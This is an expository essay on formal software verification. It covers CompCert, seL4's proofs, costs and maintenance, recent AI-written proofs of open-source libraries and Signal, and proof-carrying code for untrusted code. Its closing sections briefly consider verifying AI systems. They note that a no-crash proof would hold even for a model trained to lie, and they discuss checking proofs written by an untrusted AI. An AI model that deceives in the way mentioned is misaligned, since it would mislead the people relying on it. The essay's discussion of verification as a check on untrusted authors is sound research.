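CompCert compiled some programs incorrectly, including one that contained the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison should always be true. CompCert treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295, so the comparison came out false. This bug and five like it were in the part of the front end that Leroy had not verified. Two more came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which put no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that does not exist, though the assembler rejected it.

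Leroy responded partly by extending the proof to cover the faulty conversions between number types. Yang and colleagues then tested the early 2011 development version for about six years of processor time and never found it producing incorrect code. They found no bugs in CompCert's optimisation passes, although they found some in those of every other compiler they tested.

This is probably the best evidence that a proof about a realistic program holds in practice. All the errors were in the trusted base, which the proof doesn't cover. CompCert optimises less than GCC and LLVM, so it has fewer places to go wrong. That must explain some of the difference, but it seems unlikely to explain why none were found in the verified part.

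Leroy's Coq development (Coq is a proof assistant, since renamed Rocq) has 42,000 lines and took about three person-years. Roughly 5,900 lines (14%) are the compiler itself, 10% define what programs in the various languages mean, and roughly 32,000 lines (76%) are proof. There are therefore between five and six lines of proof per line of compiler. On Leroy's benchmarks, code compiled by CompCert ran 7% slower than code from GCC at its first optimisation level and 12% slower than at its second.

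### seL4 at three levels of detail

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so any bug in it can do unlimited damage. A microkernel such as seL4 is a kernel kept as small as possible. It switches between programs, passes messages, hands out memory and enforces access rights, while device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly.

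The seL4 team described the kernel at three levels of detail in the proof assistant Isabelle. The descriptions differ, for example, in how they specify the scheduler, the part that decides which thread (running task) goes next.

- The abstract specification, 4,900 lines long, says what each operation does. For scheduling, it says to pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread.
- The executable specification, 13,000 lines, says how. It searches a set of queues from the highest priority down and takes the first thread that can run.
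- The C code does the same with linked lists, pointers and tightly packed bits.

The seL4 proof shows refinement, which means that each level allows every behaviour of the level below it. Like CompCert's proof, it matches the steps of two descriptions, but in the opposite direction. For each step the C code can take, the proof finds a matching step in the specification. It works in this direction because the specification allows many choices of which thread to run, and the C code makes only one.

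It follows that, if the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop or follows a bad pointer. The model lets programs running on the kernel do anything with what they can access, so the result holds even if those programs are faulty or hostile.

Most of the work went into proving invariants, statements that must be true before and after every operation. Suppose the scheduler keeps threads in a list where each entry points to the next and previous entries. The invariant is that these pointers agree. The proof has to cover every function that writes to memory, not just those that edit the list, because any of them could damage the list by accident. The team proved over 150 invariants, many of which depend on one another. This took 80% of the effort in the first refinement step, from the abstract to the executable specification.

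The 2009 proof went only as far as the C code and relied on GCC to compile it correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a later proof that extends the result to the binary, the machine code that actually runs. An automatic tool converts the C and the machine code of each function into graphs, then uses two SMT solvers to show that the graphs match. At GCC's first optimisation level, this worked for every function in the original proof except those that control the hardware directly. At the second level, it worked for 214 of 266 functions. A theorem like CompCert's would not have helped much here, because kernels deliberately break the rules of standard C and the theorem doesn't cover code that breaks them.

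### Integrity and confidentiality

A proof that the code matches the specification does not show that the specification itself is good. The team therefore also proved security theorems about the abstract specification. Because the code refines that specification, the theorems hold for the code too.

Integrity means that a program cannot change anything it has no authority to change. Under a related theorem, a program also cannot gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it. Both are statements about single steps of the kernel, and they require the policy to permit every difference between the state before a step and the state after it.

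Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn what it has no right to read. It is harder to state because reading data does not change it. The theorem compares two hypothetical runs whose starting states look the same to the program but may differ in everything hidden from it. After one step of the kernel, the two states must still look the same to the program.

Refinement alone does not guarantee this property. Suppose the specification says that a public variable v1 may become either 0 or 1, and the code sets v1 to 0 if a secret bit is 1, and to 1 otherwise. The code meets the specification, since both values are allowed, but anyone who reads v1 learns the secret bit. Klein and colleagues had to remove this kind of freedom from the abstract specification and repair the old proofs to match. The scheduler's choice of what to run next could also depend on hidden information, so they changed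 it to switch between separated groups of programs on a fixed schedule.

The assumptions about hardware, hand-written assembly and start-up code apply to all of these theorems. The start-up code makes up about 1,200 of the 8,700 lines of C, and the hardware assumptions include the caches and the tables that translate memory addresses. The security theorems need more:

- Devices must not write to memory on their own, a common feature called direct memory access.
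- Someone must have set up the system according to the access policy.
- For confidentiality, all interrupts except the timer's must be off, so drivers have to keep checking whether their device needs attention.
- Nobody may be listening to the clock. None of the formal models includes time, so a program might still infer a secret from how long something takes.

Timing attacks on processors are real, and Klein and colleagues say that the confidentiality theorem is "not an iron-clad statement of security". It still rules out whole classes of attack, and a security reviewer can use it to see where to look for the rest.

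### What seL4 cost

The 2014 paper breaks the effort down:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proof tools and libraries that other projects can reuse | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications in Isabelle | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
| Integrity | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality, including changes to the kernel and earlier proofs | 3.4 |
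| Proof from C to binary | 2 |

The original seL4 project is usually summarized as 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. The first three figures are in the 2009 paper, but only about 11 of the 20 person-years went into seL4 itself, and the 200,000 lines include libraries and proofs that a tool generated. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, has described all 200,000 lines as manually written, but the 2009 paper counts 110,000 lines for the first refinement step and 55,000 for the second. Using those 165,000 lines, the ratio is 19, or 22 if one counts only the 7,500 lines of C that the proof covers, which exclude the start-up code.

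Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's designers, thinks people should stop quoting such ratios of proof length to code length. His example in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) is a function that sorts a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in order and have the right length, a function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies it. If every output number must also occur in the input, a function could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. Each stronger specification needs a longer proof while the code stays the same, so a low ratio may only mean that the proof establishes very little.

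Heiser's figures for some verified systems, in thousands of lines, show the problem. The CompCert row comes from Leroy's percentages.

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Ratio of proof to code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 |
| CertiKOS kernel | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 |
| SeKVM, which runs virtual machines | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 |
| Ironclad, secure applications with largely automatic proofs | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 |
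| CompCert | 5.9 | 4.2 | 32 | 5.4 |

seL4 is expensive partly because its specification is the largest. That can't be the whole story, since CompCert's is nearly as large and needed a fifth of the proof.

Money is a better measure than lines of code for judging whether the proof was worth doing. Klein and colleagues estimated that the kernel and its correctness proof together cost $362 per line of code. The industry's rule of thumb for a high grade of security certification, which offers weaker assurance, was about $1,000 per line. Klein and colleagues expected that a team repeating the work on a new kernel, with the tools already in place, could do the proof in six person-years.

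The proof also exposed bugs. Before the C stage began, students had used the kernel in several projects and another team had started moving it to a different processor, which turned up 16 defects. The C stage then exposed 144 more. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places somebody had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The first refinement step had already exposed the design errors.

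### Changing verified code

A proof applies to one exact version of a program, so changing the program can invalidate part of the proof. The seL4 team found that how much of the proof still held depended on how much code changed, how many invariants the change affected and how localised it was. For local, low-level changes, the effort of repairing the proof was roughly proportional to the size of the change.

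A small local optimisation that took a day to write took one person two or three days to verify. A new system call, which combined some existing ones, also took a day to write, and less than a week to verify. Adding interrupts and a full memory management system took several months of design and coding, and the proof took between one and a half and two person-years.

The worst case was adding reply capabilities, which are one-off permissions to answer a message. The change involved less than 5% of the code, but the kernel now had to create and delete permissions in the middle of other operations, which earlier proofs had assumed never happened. Repairing those proofs took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

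The effort of verification influences which improvements people make. The team wrote a fast route for short messages that took 224 processor cycles, close to the 206 of a comparable kernel with hand-written assembly code. Verifying it took five person-months and uncovered several defects in rare cases. Fixing them raised the time to 259 cycles, and further work brought it back to 227. By 2014 an unverified version took 188. Klein and colleagues saw no reason those optimisations couldn't be verified, but the gains were small, and the fastest code changed with each new processor.

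Verification also saves some work. Programmers spend much of their time fixing bugs in ordinary software, but the verified part of seL4 needs no fixes for implementation bugs. The team reruns every proof automatically after each change, as other projects rerun tests, so it finds out at once which parts have broken. It has kept doing this as the proofs have grown to more than 600,000 lines.

### Does the cost grow with the square of the size?

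seL4 is tiny by the standards of modern software, so a lot depends on how the cost grows. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, looked at 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems) from four parts of the seL4 proof and two other large Isabelle projects, about 215,000 lines of proof in all. They measured each lemma's statement by the number of different definitions it involved, and compared that with the total number of lines needed to prove it. In every project the length of the proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement.

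Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) report in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that a quadratic curve accounts for about 94% of the variation in proof length for the seL4 invariants. Their count leaves out any definition that appears in a statement but isn't used in its proof, and without this adjustment the correlation is much weaker in most of the projects. Nobody knows for certain which definitions a proof will use before writing it, so the adjusted measure is less useful for forecasting than the 94% suggests. The steepness of the curve also varies widely between projects. A later study of about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs found a good quadratic fit in only about 50, though software verification was well represented among them.

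In seL4, code length is proportional to specification length, and working time is proportional to proof length. Combined with the previous finding, this suggests that effort should grow with the square of the system's size. Klein and colleagues are cautious about combining the three studies because they did not measure quite the same things.

Suppose the quadratic relationship holds anyway for a system ten times the size of seL4, with 87,000 lines of C. The proof would be 100 times as long, at 16.5 million lines, or 190 lines of proof for each line of code. At the original rate, it would take 1,100 person-years. A system a hundred times the size of seL4, with 870,000 lines of C, would take an estimated 110,000 person-years, which is effectively impossible for people working by hand.

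The history of seL4 is a reason not to take the quadratic rule too literally. Interrupts and memory management added 37% to the code of the prototype. The rule would predict an 88% increase in proof effort, since 1.37² is about 1.88, but the actual increase was around 32%. For reply capabilities, which involved less than 5% of the code, the rule predicts an increase of at most 10%, but the actual increase was 17%. These cases suggest that the important quantity is how many existing invariants a piece of code can disturb. However, two cases don't refute a statistical trend, and code size is only a stand-in for the size of the statements.

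If that is right, good design can change the growth rate. Heiser gives the simplest version of the argument. If a specification of size S costs cS² to verify, then k separate modules of size S/k cost

k × c(S/k)² = cS²/k.

Separately verifying ten modules, each as large as seL4, would take ten times as much work as verifying seL4, instead of 100 times. But each module also needs a specification of its interface to the others. If that makes every module's specification g times as large, the total work is multiplied by g². With ten modules, this cancels the saving once g reaches √10, a little over 3, even without counting the work of proving that the modules work together. Still, the specifications could grow a lot before reaching that point.

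In CompCert, the proof of each pass depends only on the meaning of its input and output languages, not on how the other passes work. The 32,000 lines of proof cover 14 passes, an average of about 2,300 lines each. This separation is probably a large part of why CompCert took so much less effort to verify than seL4.

Heiser doubts that anyone could divide up seL4 in the same way. He describes a microkernel as what is "left when you pull all the easy bits out", and almost everything in that remainder is connected to almost everything else. The rival kernels he has seen described as more modular all sacrifice some generality or speed.

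seL4 can keep the programs that run on top of it apart. The Boeing helicopter's mission computer ran flight-critical software next to an ordinary, unverified Linux system. A team of professional attackers was given full control of the Linux system and could not break out of it, though the same team had successfully attacked earlier versions of the programme's vehicles. Nobody had to prove anything about Linux's millions of lines of code, because seL4 is proven to limit what Linux can reach. This works for properties like "cannot write to the flight controller's memory", but it doesn't help show that the flight controller flies well.

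### Programs built for their proofs

Both teams verified software they had written for that purpose. The seL4 team first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language that makes it easy to see what each function can affect, and then translated it into C by hand. They avoided several common C features, including `goto`, calls through function pointers, and pointers to local variables. The kernel checks for interrupts only at a few chosen points, because allowing them anywhere would have required the team to prove that every intermediate state is safe. The verified version runs on a single processor core. During the proof, the team made hundreds more changes to the specifications and code just to make the reasoning easier.

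They think much of this improved the kernel. Writing a prototype in Haskell first seems to have saved work even before any proof. The prototype and kernel together took 2.2 person-years, compared with an estimated four for writing a similar system the usual way. But because interrupts were off most of the time, seL4 could only guarantee a response to one within about half a millisecond, while commercial real-time systems typically claim a few microseconds.

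Other verification projects were less successful. In the 1970s a team at UCLA spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix and finished about 20% of the proofs, and the simplifications needed for verification made the kernel ten times slower. A later project, Verisoft XT, set out to verify Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running virtual machines. According to Klein and colleagues, the project eventually abandoned that proof and demonstrated some of its techniques on a small, idealised substitute. Like seL4, Hyper-V is an explicit program, but its developers had not written it with a proof in mind.

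CompCert and seL4 also each had a job that somebody could describe and that stayed the same for years. The talk *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) describes compilers as "complicated programs with a simple specification". The compiled code should do what the source code specifies, and adding a cleverer optimisation doesn't change that requirement. The hard part is defining what a C program means, and a standards committee had already worked on that for decades.

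A kernel's specification can't be stated in one sentence, but the seL4 team could draw on years of experience with earlier kernels in the same family, called L4. They also narrowed the job by having seL4 provide ways to share memory and processor time while leaving other programs to decide who gets what. The proof therefore only has to show that the sharing mechanism works, whatever those programs decide. Writing the abstract specification took four person-months, and the team then made some 300 changes to it during the first refinement proof.

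## Has AI made proofs about programs cheap?

The seL4 team wrote about 15,000 lines of proof for each person-year it spent on the kernel's correctness. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote about 180 million lines in a project that took a few weeks in 2026. At the seL4 team's rate, that would be 12,000 person-years of work. A line of Claude's proof probably establishes less than a line of seL4's, but even if a hundred of Claude's lines were equivalent to one of seL4's, the total would still be 120 person-years.

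Kleppmann (2025) expected something like this in *Prediction*, arguing that writing proofs is one of the best uses of a language model. It doesn't matter if the model makes things up, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. An ordinary program, by contrast, can look right and go into use with a bug in it.

### Twelve thousand small tasks

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) measured how well language models could do this on small problems. It has 12,504 tasks: 3,029 in Dafny, a language designed for verification; 2,334 in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs; and 7,141 in Lean. Each task gives the model a formal specification, and the model solves it by returning a program and enough of a proof for Dafny, Verus or Lean to accept it.

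A typical exercise of this kind asks for the largest number in a list. In Dafny the specification could be

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == m
```

The two `ensures` lines require that no entry exceeds m and that m is one of the entries. The program is easy to write. It starts with the first entry, goes through the rest, and keeps the larger number each time. The model must also supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that m is the largest of the first k entries. Dafny then uses an SMT solver to check automatically that the invariant holds at the start (k = 1), that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the specification when k reaches the length of the list. The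 invariant is therefore the only part of the proof that the model has to write.

Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These rates count a task as solved if any of the models solved it, so a single model did worse. In one comparison on Verus tasks, the best model solved 30.7% and all nine together solved 46.8%. The languages rank as one would expect, because Dafny's solver fills in most of the steps, while an author in Lean usually has to spell out much more of the argument. Verus also relies on a solver, but it checks Rust code, and Rust has strict rules about which part of a program may change which data. The models had also probably seen far less Verus code than ordinary Rust.

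Adding an English description of the task made almost no difference. On one set of Dafny tasks, the pooled rate was 87.3% without the description and 86.6% with it. That makes sense if the specification already determines what the program must do.

The models were improving quickly. DafnyBench is an older set of 782 programs that supplies the code and asks the model only to add the invariants and other hints. The pooled success rate on it reached 96.8%, and the best single model, a version of Claude Opus, got 89.2%. A year earlier, the best published result was 68%.

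### How much expert time AI saves

These tasks are the size of programming exercises. By May 2026 researchers were testing models under conditions closer to real work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, keeps the vericoding tasks as its main broad test but adds Dalek Bench, in which a model must complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing codebase. Others were already using AI for proofs they needed, and some compared the time this took with how long the work would have taken by hand.

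- Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. (A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data.) According to Lean (2026), the result was 39,000 lines in 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled the routine cases. Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies, and working out how to reason about function calls took two days.
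- *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof about a compiler that took about 96 hours with AI, where a person would have needed months.
- Theorem's *lf-lean*, from a company that specialises in formal methods, is a translation of 1,276 statements from the proof assistant Rocq into Lean. AI translated and proved 97% of them. The project took about two person-days of human effort. Theorem estimates that verification by hand would have taken about 2.75 person-years, roughly 350 times as long.
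- The blockchain developer behind Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* proved by hand in July 2025 that every transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. This took four person-weeks. Category now expects that AI agents could do over 95% of that proof, though it hasn't measured this.

Most of these estimates were made by the people who did the work, and nobody did the same proof twice to compare. Sergey's proof went four or five times faster and Theorem's 350 times faster, a difference that better models can't fully explain. Sergey was proving one large theorem that needed new ideas. Theorem had a thousand tasks of the same kind and could define once what makes a translation correct. A program then produced the exact statement to prove for each task, so the human effort stayed roughly constant however many tasks there were.

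### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Theorem and Anthropic then applied the same approach to real software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, all of them in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes such libraries to find bugs.

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Someone first has to write a fuzz test for each library, a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to part of the library. The function may also contain assertions, which stop the program if a condition is false. A fuzz test for a compression library could compress the bytes, decompress the result, and assert that it matches the original.

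Let B be the compiled program that contains both the fuzz test and the library. A fuzzer runs B on one input after another and checks that it exits normally each time. The theorem has the same content with a "for all" in front:

for every input d shorter than 64 MB, B exits normally when run on d.

There are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that exiting normally means no crash, no memory-safety error (such as writing past the end of an array) and no failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, the proof assistant that Leroy used for CompCert, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work covered 239 fuzz tests, or entry points, and took a few weeks.

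This was a clever choice of target because the laborious part of the specification already existed. Programmers had written the fuzz tests over many years, and a general recipe could turn each one into a theorem without anyone studying the library.

A proof can expose bugs that fuzzing misses. Suppose a file format starts with a four-byte tag and a length n. For one tag, the program copies n bytes into a 16-byte buffer, and the programmer forgot to check n. Random bytes match that tag about once in 4.3 billion tries. Real fuzzers do much better because they track which branches of the program run and build on inputs that reach new ones, but bugs that need several unusual conditions at once can still go undetected for years. A proof has to cover every branch, so it must show that n ≤ 16 before the copy. If nothing earlier in the program guarantees that, the proof can't be completed, and Claude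 has to work out whether the missing fact is true but unproved or the program is wrong.

The program was often wrong. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some of the theorems are therefore about repaired versions of the libraries. Claude could not prove some targets, and Anthropic is publishing only the specifications for those.

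Nobody wrote these libraries with a proof in mind, whereas the developers of CompCert and seL4 wrote their code to suit the proof. Hyper-V wasn't written for a proof either, and the attempt to verify it failed. But the property proved here is much weaker than the one the Hyper-V project was after, which surely made it easier to work with code that wasn't written for a proof.

### What a proof about a compiled program covers

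Claude's theorems are about machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. They also cover everything that runs inside the process, including the standard C library and the start-up code. A proof about source code can miss bugs in those places. For instance, ten AI agents wrote and verified a version of the compression library zlib in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that later fuzzing of this version found a buffer overflow in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

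However, Claude's theorems describe a simplified machine. According to EconoTimes, it has a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves, and the program runs in a single thread with all its libraries built in. RISC-V has a small, tidy instruction set. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different C library that they load separately.

The security firm Zellic started on x86 in mid-September 2026, and *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives some idea of how much harder the usual setting would be. The C library that Anthropic used, musl, compares two strings with 14 instructions on RISC-V, four of which are branches. The version that glibc, the usual library on Linux, picked for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. An ordinary C program on x86 with glibc also runs about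 ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching its own first line.

Even so, by the end of October Zellic had a proof that covers a complete run of a small x86 program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Its engineers guided AI models through the work. The theorem assumes one specific processor, that requests to Linux for memory always succeed, and that nothing outside interferes with the process. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, as long as the program does nothing forbidden first. So the restriction to RISC-V seems to reflect the effort needed to support other processors, and it is probably temporary.

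In at least one case, Claude's proof rules out wrong answers as well as crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to the published standard for the format.

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes a different approach, applied to CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. A Claude model rewrote CPython's functions line by line in Lean. Andrews and Zhang tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before the model proved theorems about it. A second agent, which hadn't written the function, had to accept the result. By November 2026 the project had produced 613,318 lines of Lean and covered 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython. It also led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

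The proofs in that project are about the Lean copies, and only testing connects those copies to the C code that people run. This approach takes less work than proving the connection, can handle a much larger program, and clearly works for finding bugs. But an adversary who wrote the C code could hide behavior that appears only on inputs the tests didn't include, so the result can't replace a proof about the C code itself.

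### Signal

Not crashing is a low standard for a messaging app, because a version of Signal that sent every message unencrypted could meet it. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported more demanding proofs. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that agents from a system called AlphaProof Code verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions, with proofs in Lean.

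The Signal protocol is a set of rules that two phones use to agree on secret keys and keep replacing them as messages go back and forth. Cryptographers have studied the rules for years, but programmers can still make mistakes in following them, such as using a key twice or skipping a signature check. Such a mistake can undo the protection without any visible sign. Proving the compiled program correct shows that the code on the phone follows the rules.

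Statements about secrecy look quite different from "the program exits normally". Cryptographers usually define secrecy with a game. An attacker picks two messages, the system encrypts one at random, and the attacker guesses which. The encryption is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. This resembles the seL4 team's definition of confidentiality, which also compares two runs that differ only in the hidden information. Unlike the seL4 theorem, a proof of this kind of secrecy needs an unproved assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for the attacker to solve.

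EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that DeepMind's proofs cover selected guarantees for a small test program, not the whole Signal app. The program is built around the parts of Signal's library that handle one-to-one sessions and messages. Ferreira (2026), in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, describes the work as cooperation between humans and AI.

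Kohli and Chaudhuri put the proof's length at over three million lines, and EconoTimes puts it at about 6.5 million. Both can be right, since "over three million" is only a minimum and line counts depend heavily on what one includes, as they did for seL4. These figures make the proof between 18 and 40 times as long as seL4's. About 26,000 lines belong to the trusted base, which people have to check themselves. That is less than 1% of the total on either count, but five times the length of seL4's abstract specification.

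### Why the proofs got longer

One of the parsers Claude verified has 391 lines of C and a proof of about 630,000 lines. That is about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 19 for seL4 (or 23 in the version usually quoted), so by this measure AI has made verification about 80 times worse.

The two ratios count different things, however. The seL4 proof covers only seL4's own C code, since proving the compiled binary was a later project. The parser's proof covers the whole compiled process, most of which is not the parser. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. If a line of C compiles to roughly five instructions, 391 lines make about 2,000, and the other 16,000 instructions in a binary of that size come from the C library and the start-up code. On the same assumption, seL4 has about 43,000 instructions and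 needed around four lines of proof for each. Measured per instruction, the gap between the two projects is therefore about 8 to 1, rather than 80 to 1.

Some of what remains comes from working with machine code. A proof about C source code can treat `x = a[i]` as one step. In machine code, the same line becomes several instructions that calculate an address, load a value and store it, and the proof must track every register and memory location they use. Claude also had less reason to keep its proofs short. The seL4 team spent its own time on each line, so it put effort into general lemmas that it could reuse. For an AI that writes millions of lines a week, it may be easier to prove similar facts again.

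The difference in what the theorems establish would suggest the opposite. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does only what its specification allows, while most of the parser's proof shows only that nothing crashes. A proof that the parser always reads its files correctly would be even longer. Heiser's complaint about such ratios applies more strongly here, and with AI the ratios are no longer even a rough guide to cost.

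### What still costs money and time

Expert labour used to be nearly all of the cost, but a proof with a settled statement now needs far less of it. Computing has replaced some of that cost, and the amount can be roughly guessed. Suppose a line of proof takes ten tokens, the units of text a language model produces, and a million tokens cost $25. Then 180 million finished lines cost $45,000. Reasoning and failed attempts use far more tokens, so suppose they multiply the bill by a hundred, to $4.5 million, or about $19,000 for each of the 239 proofs. By comparison, the seL4 kernel and its proof cost about $3.1 million at the team's own estimate of $362 per line of code. The guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even then a proof of this kind would cost a small fraction of what seL4 did.

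Proofs need more work whenever the program changes. A proof about a binary breaks especially easily, because compiling the same source code with a newer compiler can move values into different registers and functions to different addresses. But repairing proofs was one of the jobs that Claude did well for Sergey. The seL4 team's most laborious repair took about a person-year, and an AI might need only days for a similar one. However, none of these projects has yet kept its proofs up to date through years of changes, as the seL4 team has.

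Reading the specification has become easier only in some cases. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Succinct's developers used Claude to verify a cryptographic protocol, and most of their own work went into the statements and definitions, which they reviewed over dozens of rounds. A protocol can require someone to check that a thousand lines of Lean mean what they should. Succinct had Claude lay out the formal statements next to English versions, which helped, and found the review much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, similarly find that as proofs take less work, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications, building models and choosing what to assume. They work for a company that sells such services, but their experience matches Succinct's.

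The exceptions are projects like Theorem's, where people review one general recipe and AI applies it hundreds of times. Reviewing the recipe that turns fuzz tests into theorems takes the same effort for 239 tests as for 10,000. This works well for properties that every program should have, but it doesn't help with a property that matters for only one program, because somebody still has to write and read a specification for it.

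### From parsers to AI systems

A successor written as a program would probably be much larger than any of these targets. Under the quadratic rule, a system a hundred times the size of seL4 would need 1.65 billion lines of proof. It was effectively impossible for people to write that much, but it is only nine times what Claude wrote in a few weeks.

But those 180 million lines make up 239 separate proofs, averaging about 750,000 lines each, and nothing in one proof can break another. The quadratic rule is about a single system whose parts depend on each other, so Anthropic's project hardly tests it. The Signal proof is better evidence because it is several million lines about one program. It suggests AI can handle a connected proof far longer than any that people had written for a kernel or compiler. We don't know whether it could handle one several hundred times longer than the Signal proof.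 These proofs also don't deal with programs that run on thousands of chips at once, as the largest AI systems do, since Claude's theorems cover one process with one thread.

The targets also differ from an AI system in the properties to be proved. "Never crashes" applies to every program, and cryptographers spent decades working out what "secret" should mean before DeepMind's agents proved anything about it. The most important properties of an AI system don't apply to every program and have no settled definition. The program that runs a language model can be short, perhaps a thousand lines of C that read a file of weights and multiply matrices. Claude could very likely prove that it never crashes on any prompt under 64 MB. If the theorem treats the weights as part of the input, it would hold for every set of weights of the right size, including those of a model trained to lie.

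## Can a program be trusted when the AI that wrote it is not?

People who rely on Claude's proofs about open-source libraries don't have to trust Claude, because Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. This approach to untrusted authors goes back to Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), which addressed a practical problem in operating systems.

A program that monitors a network usually needs only a few of the packets. It would run faster with its own filter inside the operating-system kernel, but a faulty or malicious filter there could damage anything on the machine. Kernels of the time could interpret the filter one instruction at a time, add safety checks to its machine code, or accept only filters written in a safe language. Each of these made the filter slower. In Necula and Lee's scheme, the filter's author sends a proof of safety with the machine code,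 and the kernel checks the proof once and then runs the filter at full speed. They called the combination proof-carrying code.

### A guarded array read

Suppose a kernel holds n numbers of 8 bytes each, starting at address a. A user sends it this program, which looks up the number at position i:

```
1  if i >= n, go to line 4
2  x = the number at address a + 8*i
3  return x
4  return 0
```

The position i is an unsigned integer, so it is never negative.

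The recipient, here the kernel, first publishes a safety policy. The policy defines which actions are safe, which rules of logic a proof may use, and a precondition, which specifies what the recipient guarantees will be true when the program starts. If rd(x) means "the program may read address x", the precondition here is that rd(a + 8k) holds for every whole number k with 0 ≤ k < n.

A tool called a verification-condition generator then works out what needs proving. It starts at the end of the program and goes backwards. Lines 3 and 4 read no memory, so they need nothing. Line 2 needs rd(a + 8i). Line 1 needs whatever line 4 needs if i ≥ n, and whatever line 2 needs if i < n. The condition for the whole program is therefore that, for every i, the precondition implies

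i < n ⇒ rd(a + 8i).

The author supplies the proof. If i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n because i is unsigned, so the precondition with k = i gives rd(a + 8i).

Finally, the recipient runs the generator on the code it received, and a small checker tests whether the enclosed proof establishes the resulting condition. If it does, the program runs with no further checks.

If the author wrote `i > n` in line 1, by mistake or on purpose, the condition to prove would become i ≤ n ⇒ rd(a + 8i). No proof exists, because the precondition does not cover k = n. If i were a signed integer, −1 would get past line 1, and the proof would fail at the step that needs 0 ≤ i. But changing line 4 to return 7 would leave the condition unchanged, so the old proof would still pass. Necula and Lee accept that tampering can go undetected, but only if the altered program still obeys the policy.

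A policy can do more than list the addresses a program may read. In Necula and Lee's example, a program may write to a table entry only if the tag next to it is not zero, so a safe program has to test the tag first. They suggest that a policy could also require a program to take a lock before it writes and release the lock before it finishes.

### The packet filters

Necula and Lee wrote several packet filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. Their prototype generated all the proofs automatically, and the kernel checked each one in 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran with no overhead and were faster than equivalents that relied on interpretation, inserted checks or a safe language.

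The filters contained no loops, which made the proofs much easier, since a proof about a loop needs an invariant. Necula and Lee named generating proofs automatically as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use, and AI has since removed much of that obstacle.

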